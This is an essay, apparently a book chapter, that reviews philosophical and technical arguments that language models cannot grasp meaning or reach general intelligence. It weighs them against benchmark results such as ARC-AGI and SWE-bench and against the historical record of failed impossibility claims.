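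In 2021, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". Van Duijn and colleagues explain the phrase as describing systems that join linguistic forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. People often take it to mean that models only repeat their training data. A model that proves a new theorem does more than that, but it might still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

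### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the third premise. In a 2022 paper that van Duijn and colleagues summarize, they argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, so people learn about them through their relations to other ideas, and texts are full of such relations. The argument seems right for abstract words but less convincing for "coconut" or "red".

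However, text contains a surprising amount of information even about colours. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is strongest if only causal or informational contact can connect a representation to the world. Representations might also connect to the world by being arranged in the same way as the things they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this on GPT-3. Patel and Pavlick showed the model the codes that computers use for some colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, although it had learned only from text. It also learned to use direction words in a small grid made of text characters, and could still use them when the researchers rotated the grid. Van Duijn and colleagues add that it failed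 when the words were assigned to directions at random, as one would expect if it relied on the relations between them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word vectors from language models can be mapped onto vectors from image models, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. This is close to picking out a coconut from a set of objects, which Bender and Koller said the octopus could not do. But if researchers have to fit the map using matched words and pictures, those matches supply some of the grounding.

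Skeptics object that relations do not determine what the whole network is about. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities, for example humans and intelligent ants, in worlds so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts and use the same words for them. The probability of each word w in each context c is also the same in both languages:

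P(w | c) = P′(w | c)

A language model trained on the humans' texts learns only these probabilities, so it cannot determine whether a word refers to something in the human world or the ant world. Nissani concludes that the words it learns are detached from their meanings.

The argument assumes only that such a coincidence is possible, however improbable. The ants would have to produce everything that people say about coconuts, ropes and trees, as often as people say it, in a world that has none of them. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest world that explains the messages. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who worked out how the planets move by watching a sky they could not touch. This is a good reply to the claim that learning from text is impossible, but training does not guarantee a preference for simple theories, as the orbit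 model's absurd laws of force show.

Nissani also claims that current models obviously lack internal representations of concepts, like the cells in human brains that respond selectively to one person or thing. But the features for Texas and "rabbit" that Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude may be such representations. Whether these features count as concepts is debatable, but it is not obvious that they don't.

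A theorem gives the skeptics better support. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), co-written by William Merrill, who later proved the results about chains of thought, examines how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions. An assertion is text that indicates whether two expressions have the same meaning, such as a line in a program that checks whether 2 + 3 equals 5. If each expression has the same value everywhere, assertions are enough to build representations that match if and only if the meanings do. If values can depend on context, as with "x" in a program or "here" in a conversation, the task can become uncomputable, meaning no procedure gets every case right.

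English is full of words like "here", so the theorem counts against the expectation that text can yield a complete and exact account of meaning. It does not show how often a learner would be wrong about ordinary sentences. Even the positive half of the result covers only sameness of meaning, not reference. A person could know that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same thing without knowing that it is the planet Venus.

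### Borrowed reference

In a 2024 paper that van Duijn and colleagues describe, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words must refer to things, but argue that a language model may inherit this connection from the people who wrote its training data. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community with a history of using his name. The two suggest that a model trained on the community's texts may refer to him in much the same way.

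If they are right, Nissani's coincidence does not stop a model from referring to things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm", because other speakers could tell the difference. A model might likewise be unable to tell the human world from the ant world and still refer to coconuts, because the people who wrote its training data had seen coconuts.

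Inherited reference does not answer every objection, however. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that people often confuse the objection that a model's words have no connection to the world with the objection that a model does not intend to communicate anything. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires intentions, so someone who accepts their definition can grant that "Peano" refers to Peano and still deny that the model means anything by it.

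Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned only with reference, which they distinguish from four other things that researchers call grounding: links to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding and to a store of facts. They argue that each of these connects one representation to another, so none alone provides a way out of Harnad's dictionary. For the same reason, they think a network of concepts is not enough. Many different networks are internally consistent, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world.

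Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that causes and history together connect an internal state to what it represents. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke cannot be mistaken. A brain cell that responds to edges does represent them, because evolution selected it for detecting edges, and it makes a mistake if it fires when there is no edge. They argue that some language models also have a suitable history, particularly those fine-tuned on human ratings. Presumably this is because raters prefer true answers, so training favours internal states that keep track of how things are. They do not claim that such models understand anything.

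Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, replies that this kind of fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. That may not matter if history determines function, as it did for Play-Doh. But the theory then has the odd consequence that two models with identical weights could differ in whether their words refer to anything, if developers had trained one and the other had come about by chance. Both models would give the same answers to every question, so performance can neither confirm this optimistic view nor refute Searle.

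*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the skeptics' response to the idea of borrowed meaning, arguing that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem instead of solving it. The texts they learn from already have meaning because the people who wrote them have bodies and hold one another responsible for what they say. In its view, a model adds nothing to this grounding and can only weaken it, by making things up.

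Both sides therefore trace the model's connection to coconuts through people, but they disagree about whether such an indirect connection counts. If it does not, it is hard to see how most people refer to quarks. A skeptic can answer that people rely on others for only some of their words and learned many through their own contact with things, whereas a model trained on text relies on people for all of them. That difference is real, but none of these arguments shows how much first-hand contact is enough. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of those working on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

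### Pictures, tools and bodies

Most leading models now learn from more than text, and they often act through tools. Searle argued that additions of this kind would not produce understanding. He considered a version in which the room is inside a robot and a camera sends in more Chinese symbols, and he held that the person following the rules would still understand none of them.

Bender and Koller's thesis is much more sensitive to such changes, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They accept that a model could learn meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with signs of whether the speakers understood each other, to the extent that these data reflect what people intend. They also allow that a model could get partial grounding from programs published with tests of their expected output, if its developers had equipped it to use those tests.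 Today's assistants learn from human ratings, and many also learn from pictures and from running code. By Bender and Koller's own account, their argument leaves open whether these systems can learn meaning.

Pictures also provide part of what Harnad asks for, and a robot that learned to recognise and handle objects would provide more. Coelho Mollo and Millière think neither is necessary or sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its words would be richly linked to sights, sounds and movements. Yet it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

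Tools bring a model closer to acting for itself. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete" and "file", which the octopus never had. But this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the weights only if developers later train on it. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting changes a model's internal representations. An agent can do nearly everything with a file that a person can, so this feedback may be enough to supply the meaning of "file", though it is less likely to be enough for "coconut".

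### Which part the record can test

The failed predictions count against the claim that a model trained on form must fail at new tasks. GPT-3's sums are the clearest evidence because it was a pure language model. The planning and mathematics results of 2026 are more impressive but less relevant, because the systems that produced them were trained on much more than text prediction.

The weaker claim that models use words less reliably than people who understand them has held up better. Van Duijn and colleagues cite models that could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent, unless the facts were in the prompt. Other models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it. These findings date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

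No such record can refute the claim that a system trained on form has no meaning, however well it performs. But it can take away some of the support for that claim. Bender and Koller thought that GPT-2 gave bad advice about the bear because it did not know what the words meant. For its failure to be evidence of this, failure must be more likely without meaning than with it:

P(failure | no meaning) > P(failure | meaning)

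Success is therefore more likely if the system has meaning, so by Bayes' rule a success must raise the probability that it does, even if only slightly. Anyone who says that success shows nothing must also stop citing failures as evidence. Searle can do this without weakening his argument, because he never relied on the failures.

Skeptics can still argue that the evidence from success is very weak. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that better performance may only strengthen the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify, named after a 1960s chatbot. Bender and Koller similarly say that A alone gives meaning to "Cool idea, great job!" This is a good reason to distrust the impression a fluent conversation makes, but it is less relevant to a computer-checked proof or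 a program that runs correctly. If the octopus had sent A a better catapult design that worked, A's generous reading of the message would not explain why it worked.

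## Arguments that this route cannot reach general intelligence

The arguments about planning, reasoning, world models and meaning each concern one ability. Some skeptics argue more broadly that training models on data cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definitions of general intelligence differ, and a machine could meet one while failing another.

### A theorem about human-like behaviour

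In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use "AGI" to mean human-level AI that can apply any of its beliefs to any new problem. A person, for example, can play chess, work out why an opponent left the room in anger, and later use the episode in a novel. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that building such a system by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the required computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

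They make generous assumptions. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has error-free data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, including one not yet invented. They also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

They represent a situation s as a string of n bits and a behaviour as a shorter or longer string from a finite set B. In each situation, a subset of behaviours, Bₛ, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, for which

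Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The learning method also doesn't have to find such a program reliably.

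The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of samples, each pairing a string of bits x with a single bit y. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either a short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of those problems cannot be solved quickly.

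If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run the method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

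Perfect-vs-Chance presumably has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and her co-authors call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that stops resembling people under rigorous testing.

### Which distribution?

The gap is that D changes meaning during the proof, as Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). At first D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 1 above the samples come from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on those samples, so its existence would not give anyone a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.

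The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, as the original paper's appendix requires. But under that requirement, the theorem means that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which researchers have known in outline since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the argument by applying it to other tasks. The proof uses nothing specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no computer can tractably learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The
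same steps would also rule out learning to separate bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

These tasks are learnable because the data have structure. Photographs are not random dots, and people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the related "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible learning problems. A method can still do better than others on problems whose structure suits it, and nobody has shown that human behaviour lacks such structure.

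People can't learn arbitrary patterns either. Nobody can work out the key from well-encrypted messages, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A machine that met the requirement in the appendix would be far more capable than any person.

The theorem's very low standard is another sign that it does not describe real human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet this standard. Yet a chatbot's reply to a question is very often something a person might write, while almost no random string of 500 characters is. The researchers allow that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations, but people routinely give chatbots documents of many thousands of words. Chatbots differ from people in many ways, but they do much better than chance.

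According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes very little, since a computer can also efficiently produce gibberish that no person would write. A more promising way to repair the argument would be to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance. For example, people can use pencil and paper to carry out algorithms whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the method. But the pattern may be easy to learn if the data include their written working. Without it, failure to learn is as unsurprising as failure to predict the output of a cipher with a secret random key.

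Guerzhoy accepts that human behaviour might be intractable to learn, though a proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like". In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), he adds a reason to doubt this. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing them is intractable, either a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false or people exist through extraordinary luck. This argument is weaker than his first objection, because intractability describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not whether one planet can solve one instance in four billion years. Evolution also produced people without learning from samples of human behaviour.

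A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. The Ingenia Theorem does have this problem, but the claim is too broad. Theorems about what a transformer can compute in a single pass helped explain why models do better when they write out their steps.

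Part of van Rooij and her co-authors' case still holds without the theorem. They argue that anyone who calls AGI *inevitable* on the present path needs a procedure that is sure to find it in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has one, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability.

### From complex systems to new data

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their 2022 book's thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to an unpredictable situation without preparation. Their argument has five steps.

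1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. The parts of such a system depend on one another, its behaviour varies with context, and the set of states it can enter keeps changing.
2. Complex systems produce non-ergodic processes.
3. Data from a non-ergodic process will not match the situations that a model meets later.
4. Machine learning guarantees good results only when the two match.
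5. Therefore, no trained model can have general intelligence.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of the starting amount left, while a few very lucky players have so much that the expected wealth is over 130 times the starting amount.

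The fourth step is standard theory. Training lowers a model's average error on n examples:

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is a good estimate of future error if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Otherwise, a low R̂ doesn't guarantee that future error will be low. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing new circumstances.

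### Does "no guarantee" mean "impossible"?

The third step does not follow from the second. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Across many people doing this, half of all tosses are heads, but each person's share of heads settles at either 90% or 10%. The process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, yet it is easy to learn. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads. A program that has learned about the two coins can adapt its predictions to the one being tossed, much as a language model can use the text in its prompt.

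Their own gamble is just as easy to model, because its rule fits in a sentence. They concede that the gamble does not generalize to real complex systems. The argument therefore depends mainly on its first step, the claim that such systems always exceed what any model can capture, and the mathematics of ergodicity adds little to it.

The move from the fourth step to the conclusion is also too quick. A mismatch between old and new data can be large or small. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then

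error on new data ≤ error on old data + d

If a model is wrong 2% of the time on the old distribution and d is 0.05, it is wrong at most 7% of the time on the new one. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that d is large, but they argue only that the distributions differ. If d is large, a low error rate is no longer guaranteed, but the model may still do well if what it learned also holds in the new cases, as the rules of multiplication hold for numbers it has never seen.

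Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that models will fail on sequences of tokens "absent from their training material". Almost every long prompt is such a sequence. The planning tasks with scrambled names were too, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of them. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence, but one of the puzzles in that study is the Towers of Hanoi, which is well known and therefore unlikely to be absent from the training data.

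Human learners are a serious problem for the argument. People also learn from past experience and then meet situations that differ from it, and no theorem guarantees that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain copes anyway, and they call this intelligence. So the lack of a guarantee does not prevent success in the one case of intelligence that everyone accepts. They could avoid this problem by saying that the brain contains something non-physical, but they are strict materialists.

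Landgrebe and Smith explain the difference by arguing that a computer can run only mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of the brain. When opponents reply that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, they answer that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to simulation as a practical plan, but it matters only if a machine must reproduce the brain to match what the brain does. Deep Blue played championship chess without reproducing Kasparov's brain. Similarly, developers of language models do not write down the mathematics of conversation. Training finds procedures that nobody specified. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that such implicit models can ever capture a complex system as a whole, but people get by with partial models of their surroundings.

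### What the coding tests measured

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software and are graded by each project's own tests. The best systems reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

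Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI audited 138 that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. Some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The audit was a good reason to stop using the benchmark, but memorization raises scores while tests that reject correct solutions lower them, so it does not show that models are worse at programming than their scores suggested.

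Landgrebe and Smith contrast those scores with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025. They admit that its tasks are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. But the 23% was out of date well before they used it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score had risen to 80.3% and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

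Even if the model passed every broken task without solving it properly, the other 50.3 percentage points of its score would come from the 70% of tasks that are sound, so it would still have solved about 72% of those. Some of this may come from contamination or from training on very similar problems, and OpenAI has an interest in good results for coding models. Still, a score from the first weeks of a benchmark was a poor guide to how well models would do a year later.

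Landgrebe and Smith write that the benchmark failures found in the audits do not establish their thesis, because a broken test cannot show whether a model lacks the ability. They also say that models are very effective at programming when people carefully review their output, and that unreviewed code too often causes failures. That is sound advice for a software company whether or not AGI is possible.

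### Intelligence as efficient learning

Landgrebe and Smith expect that tests with new, continually changing material would expose the limits of machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had already begun to build such tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task in his formula contributes roughly

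generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the system's training. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. If two systems perform equally well but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system scores a tenth as high.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles on small grids of coloured squares. A few examples show a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines enclose some of the black squares, and the rule is to colour the enclosed squares yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help much.

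For years, the results fit Chollet's expectations. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model in most respects, scored about 5% in 2024. He argued that a language model absorbs a large store of small programs in training and can fetch and apply a suitable one, but cannot put together a new one for a new problem. He thought larger models would store more programs but still have this weakness. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry's focus on language models had set back progress towards AGI by years.

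In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. Chollet changed his mind about what such systems could do, calling the result a genuine breakthrough and writing that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought to assemble a new program written in natural language, though OpenAI had not published how it works.

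This was less of a reversal than it may seem, because Chollet had argued against scaling up pretraining and had long recommended combining neural networks with a search for programs. Like Kambhampati's group, he can say that reasoning models are a different kind of system, but if so, his argument never ruled out the route that developers took.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, have since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score reflects how efficiently it does so compared with people.

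| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026, OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that lets the model use features OpenAI designed for managing its context.

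OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, objected. They disagree about which system is being judged. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models or measuring progress since March, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% figure is also relevant to the claim that no system built around a language model can learn unfamiliar games, because managing a long context does not supply the rules of a game. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

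These results support both sides. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% on it, though the same model had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. If the earlier puzzles had measured a general ability to learn new things, the model should have done better on the new ones. Chollet warned that developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles once a test becomes famous, which may explain the gap. But models have needed less time to do well on each new version. They took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, while the standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in only six months.

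The scores do not settle whether these models are intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but his formula also counts everything relevant that the model learned beforehand. A model trained on a large part of the internet, and perhaps on many similar games, might learn a new game as quickly as a person and still be a much less efficient learner overall. Nobody knows how to measure how much of its training was relevant. If this is the remaining objection, it concerns how much learning a machine needed rather than what it can do.

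When o3's results came out, Chollet also offered a simpler criterion, which is that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 still had such tasks in September 2026, but with OpenAI's context features, hardly any were left. A fairer check would be to give the same system a new kind of test that its developers had no chance to prepare for.

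## What a record of failed impossibility claims can show

Language models now do several things that skeptics said they could not do, and earlier machines also proved skeptics wrong. Some people conclude by induction that the remaining claims about what AI cannot do will probably turn out to be false too.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons, and Turing suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each did one narrow job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

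An impossibility claim can be a generalization from a small, unrepresentative sample, and so can a reply that cites a few famous failures of such claims, since nobody picked those failures at random.

### Claims that can fail but not succeed

Suppose someone claims that no machine will ever write a great novel. A machine that writes one would refute the claim, but if none has by 2050, the claim is still unconfirmed, because one might in 2051. Without a deadline, only a proof can settle such a claim in the skeptic's favour. So apart from proven claims, a list of settled claims without deadlines contains only failures, however good the skeptics' judgment is.

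Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for induction, shows how much this matters. If s out of n past claims have stood, and every underlying success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next claim stands is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Six well-known claims have proved false, at least in their broad forms: Bar-Hillel's about translation, Dreyfus's about chess, Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with many layers, LeCun's about the object on the table, Bender and Koller's about sums, and Kambhampati's about planning. Since none of the six held up, the next claim has a 1/8 chance of being true by Laplace's rule of succession.

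Suppose people made 14 other claims over the same period, about things machines still cannot do. The list omits them because nothing has happened to settle them. Counting them gives 14 survivors among 20 claims, and the chance that the next claim holds rises to 15/22, or about 68%. Some of the 14 may still fail, and if all of them do, the chance falls to 1/22, or about 5%. The six failures are compatible with any of these figures, so they are weak evidence about the next claim unless we also know how many claims were made.

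One way to avoid hindsight is to use a list made before the results were known, such as Turing's list of things people said a machine could never do. The skeptics have mostly been wrong about the items that performance can test. Machines now learn from experience, for example, and some people have fallen in love with chatbots. Several of the other items are constitutive claims that may never be settled, such as the claim that a machine cannot enjoy strawberries, for which there is no agreed test.

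Failed impossibility claims are also easier to remember than correct ones. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People enjoy repeating remarks like that, but have little reason to repeat an engineer's correct remark that some forgotten design would never fly. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the law of conservation of energy is a prediction that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Inventors have tried and failed to build one for centuries, yet the prediction seldom appears in lists of what experts called impossible.

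### The optimists' record

Skeptics can point to a record of overoptimistic forecasts about machines. In the 1957 talk that contained his chess forecast, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted computer music that critics would value. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, guessed in 1962 that machines would bring an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities around 1994, give or take ten years.

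Muehlhauser (2016) traced these forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the failure of those hopes made researchers more careful. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would have adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years and another 32% in 20 to 50 years, so more than half expected it by 2022.

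Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is believable because the article contains so many mistakes, including the name "Ronald Turing". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But he was discussing which jobs would go to machines, and he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving. People also exaggerate skeptics' failures when they retell them.

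The two records also differ in what can settle a claim. Good machine translation would confirm the claim that "machines will translate well one day" and refute the claim that "machines will never translate well", but its absence so far can't settle either one. If a claim includes a date, it can turn out right or wrong. Muehlhauser describes a 1966 advisory committee report that made a skeptical claim with a rough time limit. It said that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect", and it was correct.

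The optimists' failures are therefore mainly evidence about timing. Simon was wrong by thirty years about when a digital computer would become chess champion, but he was right that one could, so his mistake doesn't support the claim that it was impossible. Similarly, when a skeptic's "never" proves wrong, that is no evidence that the next achievement will come soon.

Armstrong and colleagues found few reliable ways to tell in advance whose AI forecasts to trust. Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were scattered over many decades, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. In their comparison, Dreyfus, an outsider, did much better than the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. The Dartmouth group were leading experts with a concrete plan, and by every reasonable standard they should have been the more reliable forecasters. Armstrong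 and colleagues advise making every prediction less certain and trusting explicit models more than expert judgment. Muehlhauser guesses, though he isn't sure, that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in 1965, when the right answer looked far less obvious than it does now.

### Which claims belong together?

Taking the outside view means predicting a new case from the record of similar ones. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this improves forecasts in some fields, but observe that people rarely justify their choice of cases beyond a general resemblance. A claim about language models could belong to several reference classes, which lead to different predictions.

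If the reference class is "things critics said machines could never do", the known outcomes count against skeptics, subject to the selection problem. But the class could also be "methods that were supposed to lead to human-level AI", and that record counts against optimists, because hand-written rules and expert systems both disappointed the people who expected general intelligence from them. Language models could disappoint in the same way. Both classes fit the present dispute, and there is no neutral rule for choosing between them.

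It is more helpful to divide the claims by how much they rule out. Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert, and Kambhampati's group were all largely right about the systems they had examined but wrong about what came later. Claims about one design used in one way have a much better record than claims about everything people might build from it. So "a language model cannot do this without a chain of thought" deserves much more confidence than "no system built around a language model will ever do this".

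The choice of wording also affects which claims enter the record. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine could equal the human mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence, its Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove, and Lucas thought that people could see that this sentence is true. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas's claim sets no limit on what a machine can do, so it is unclear how anyone could test it. They suggest a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Someone compiling a record has to decide which version to count, and will find more failures by always picking the strongest wording than by always picking the weakest.

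Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing a supposed pattern by asking whether it would still appear if history had gone slightly differently. If computers had stopped getting cheaper in 1970, Mac Hack would still have beaten Dreyfus, but the world chess champion might still be human and nobody could have trained networks large enough to translate well. Several of the famous impossibility claims therefore failed for a shared reason, cheaper computing. They are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures, and their relevance to a new claim depends partly on whether computing power is what the machine lacks.

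### How much an argument should change a belief

The record can still help if it is used to judge a *type of argument*. Let I mean that a capability really is impossible for some kind of system, and let A mean that somebody has offered an argument of a certain type against it. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out undecided between possible and impossible should then believe in impossibility with probability

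P(I | A) = P(A | I) / (P(A | I) + P(A | not I))

Suppose people offer such arguments against 80% of impossible capabilities, but also against 60% of possible ones. For an undecided person, hearing the argument should raise the probability that a capability is impossible from 50% to only 57% (0.8/1.4). If people offer the argument against only 5% of possible capabilities, the probability rises to 94% (0.8/0.85). The argument could sound equally convincing in both cases, which differ only in how often people make it about things that machines turn out to be able to do.

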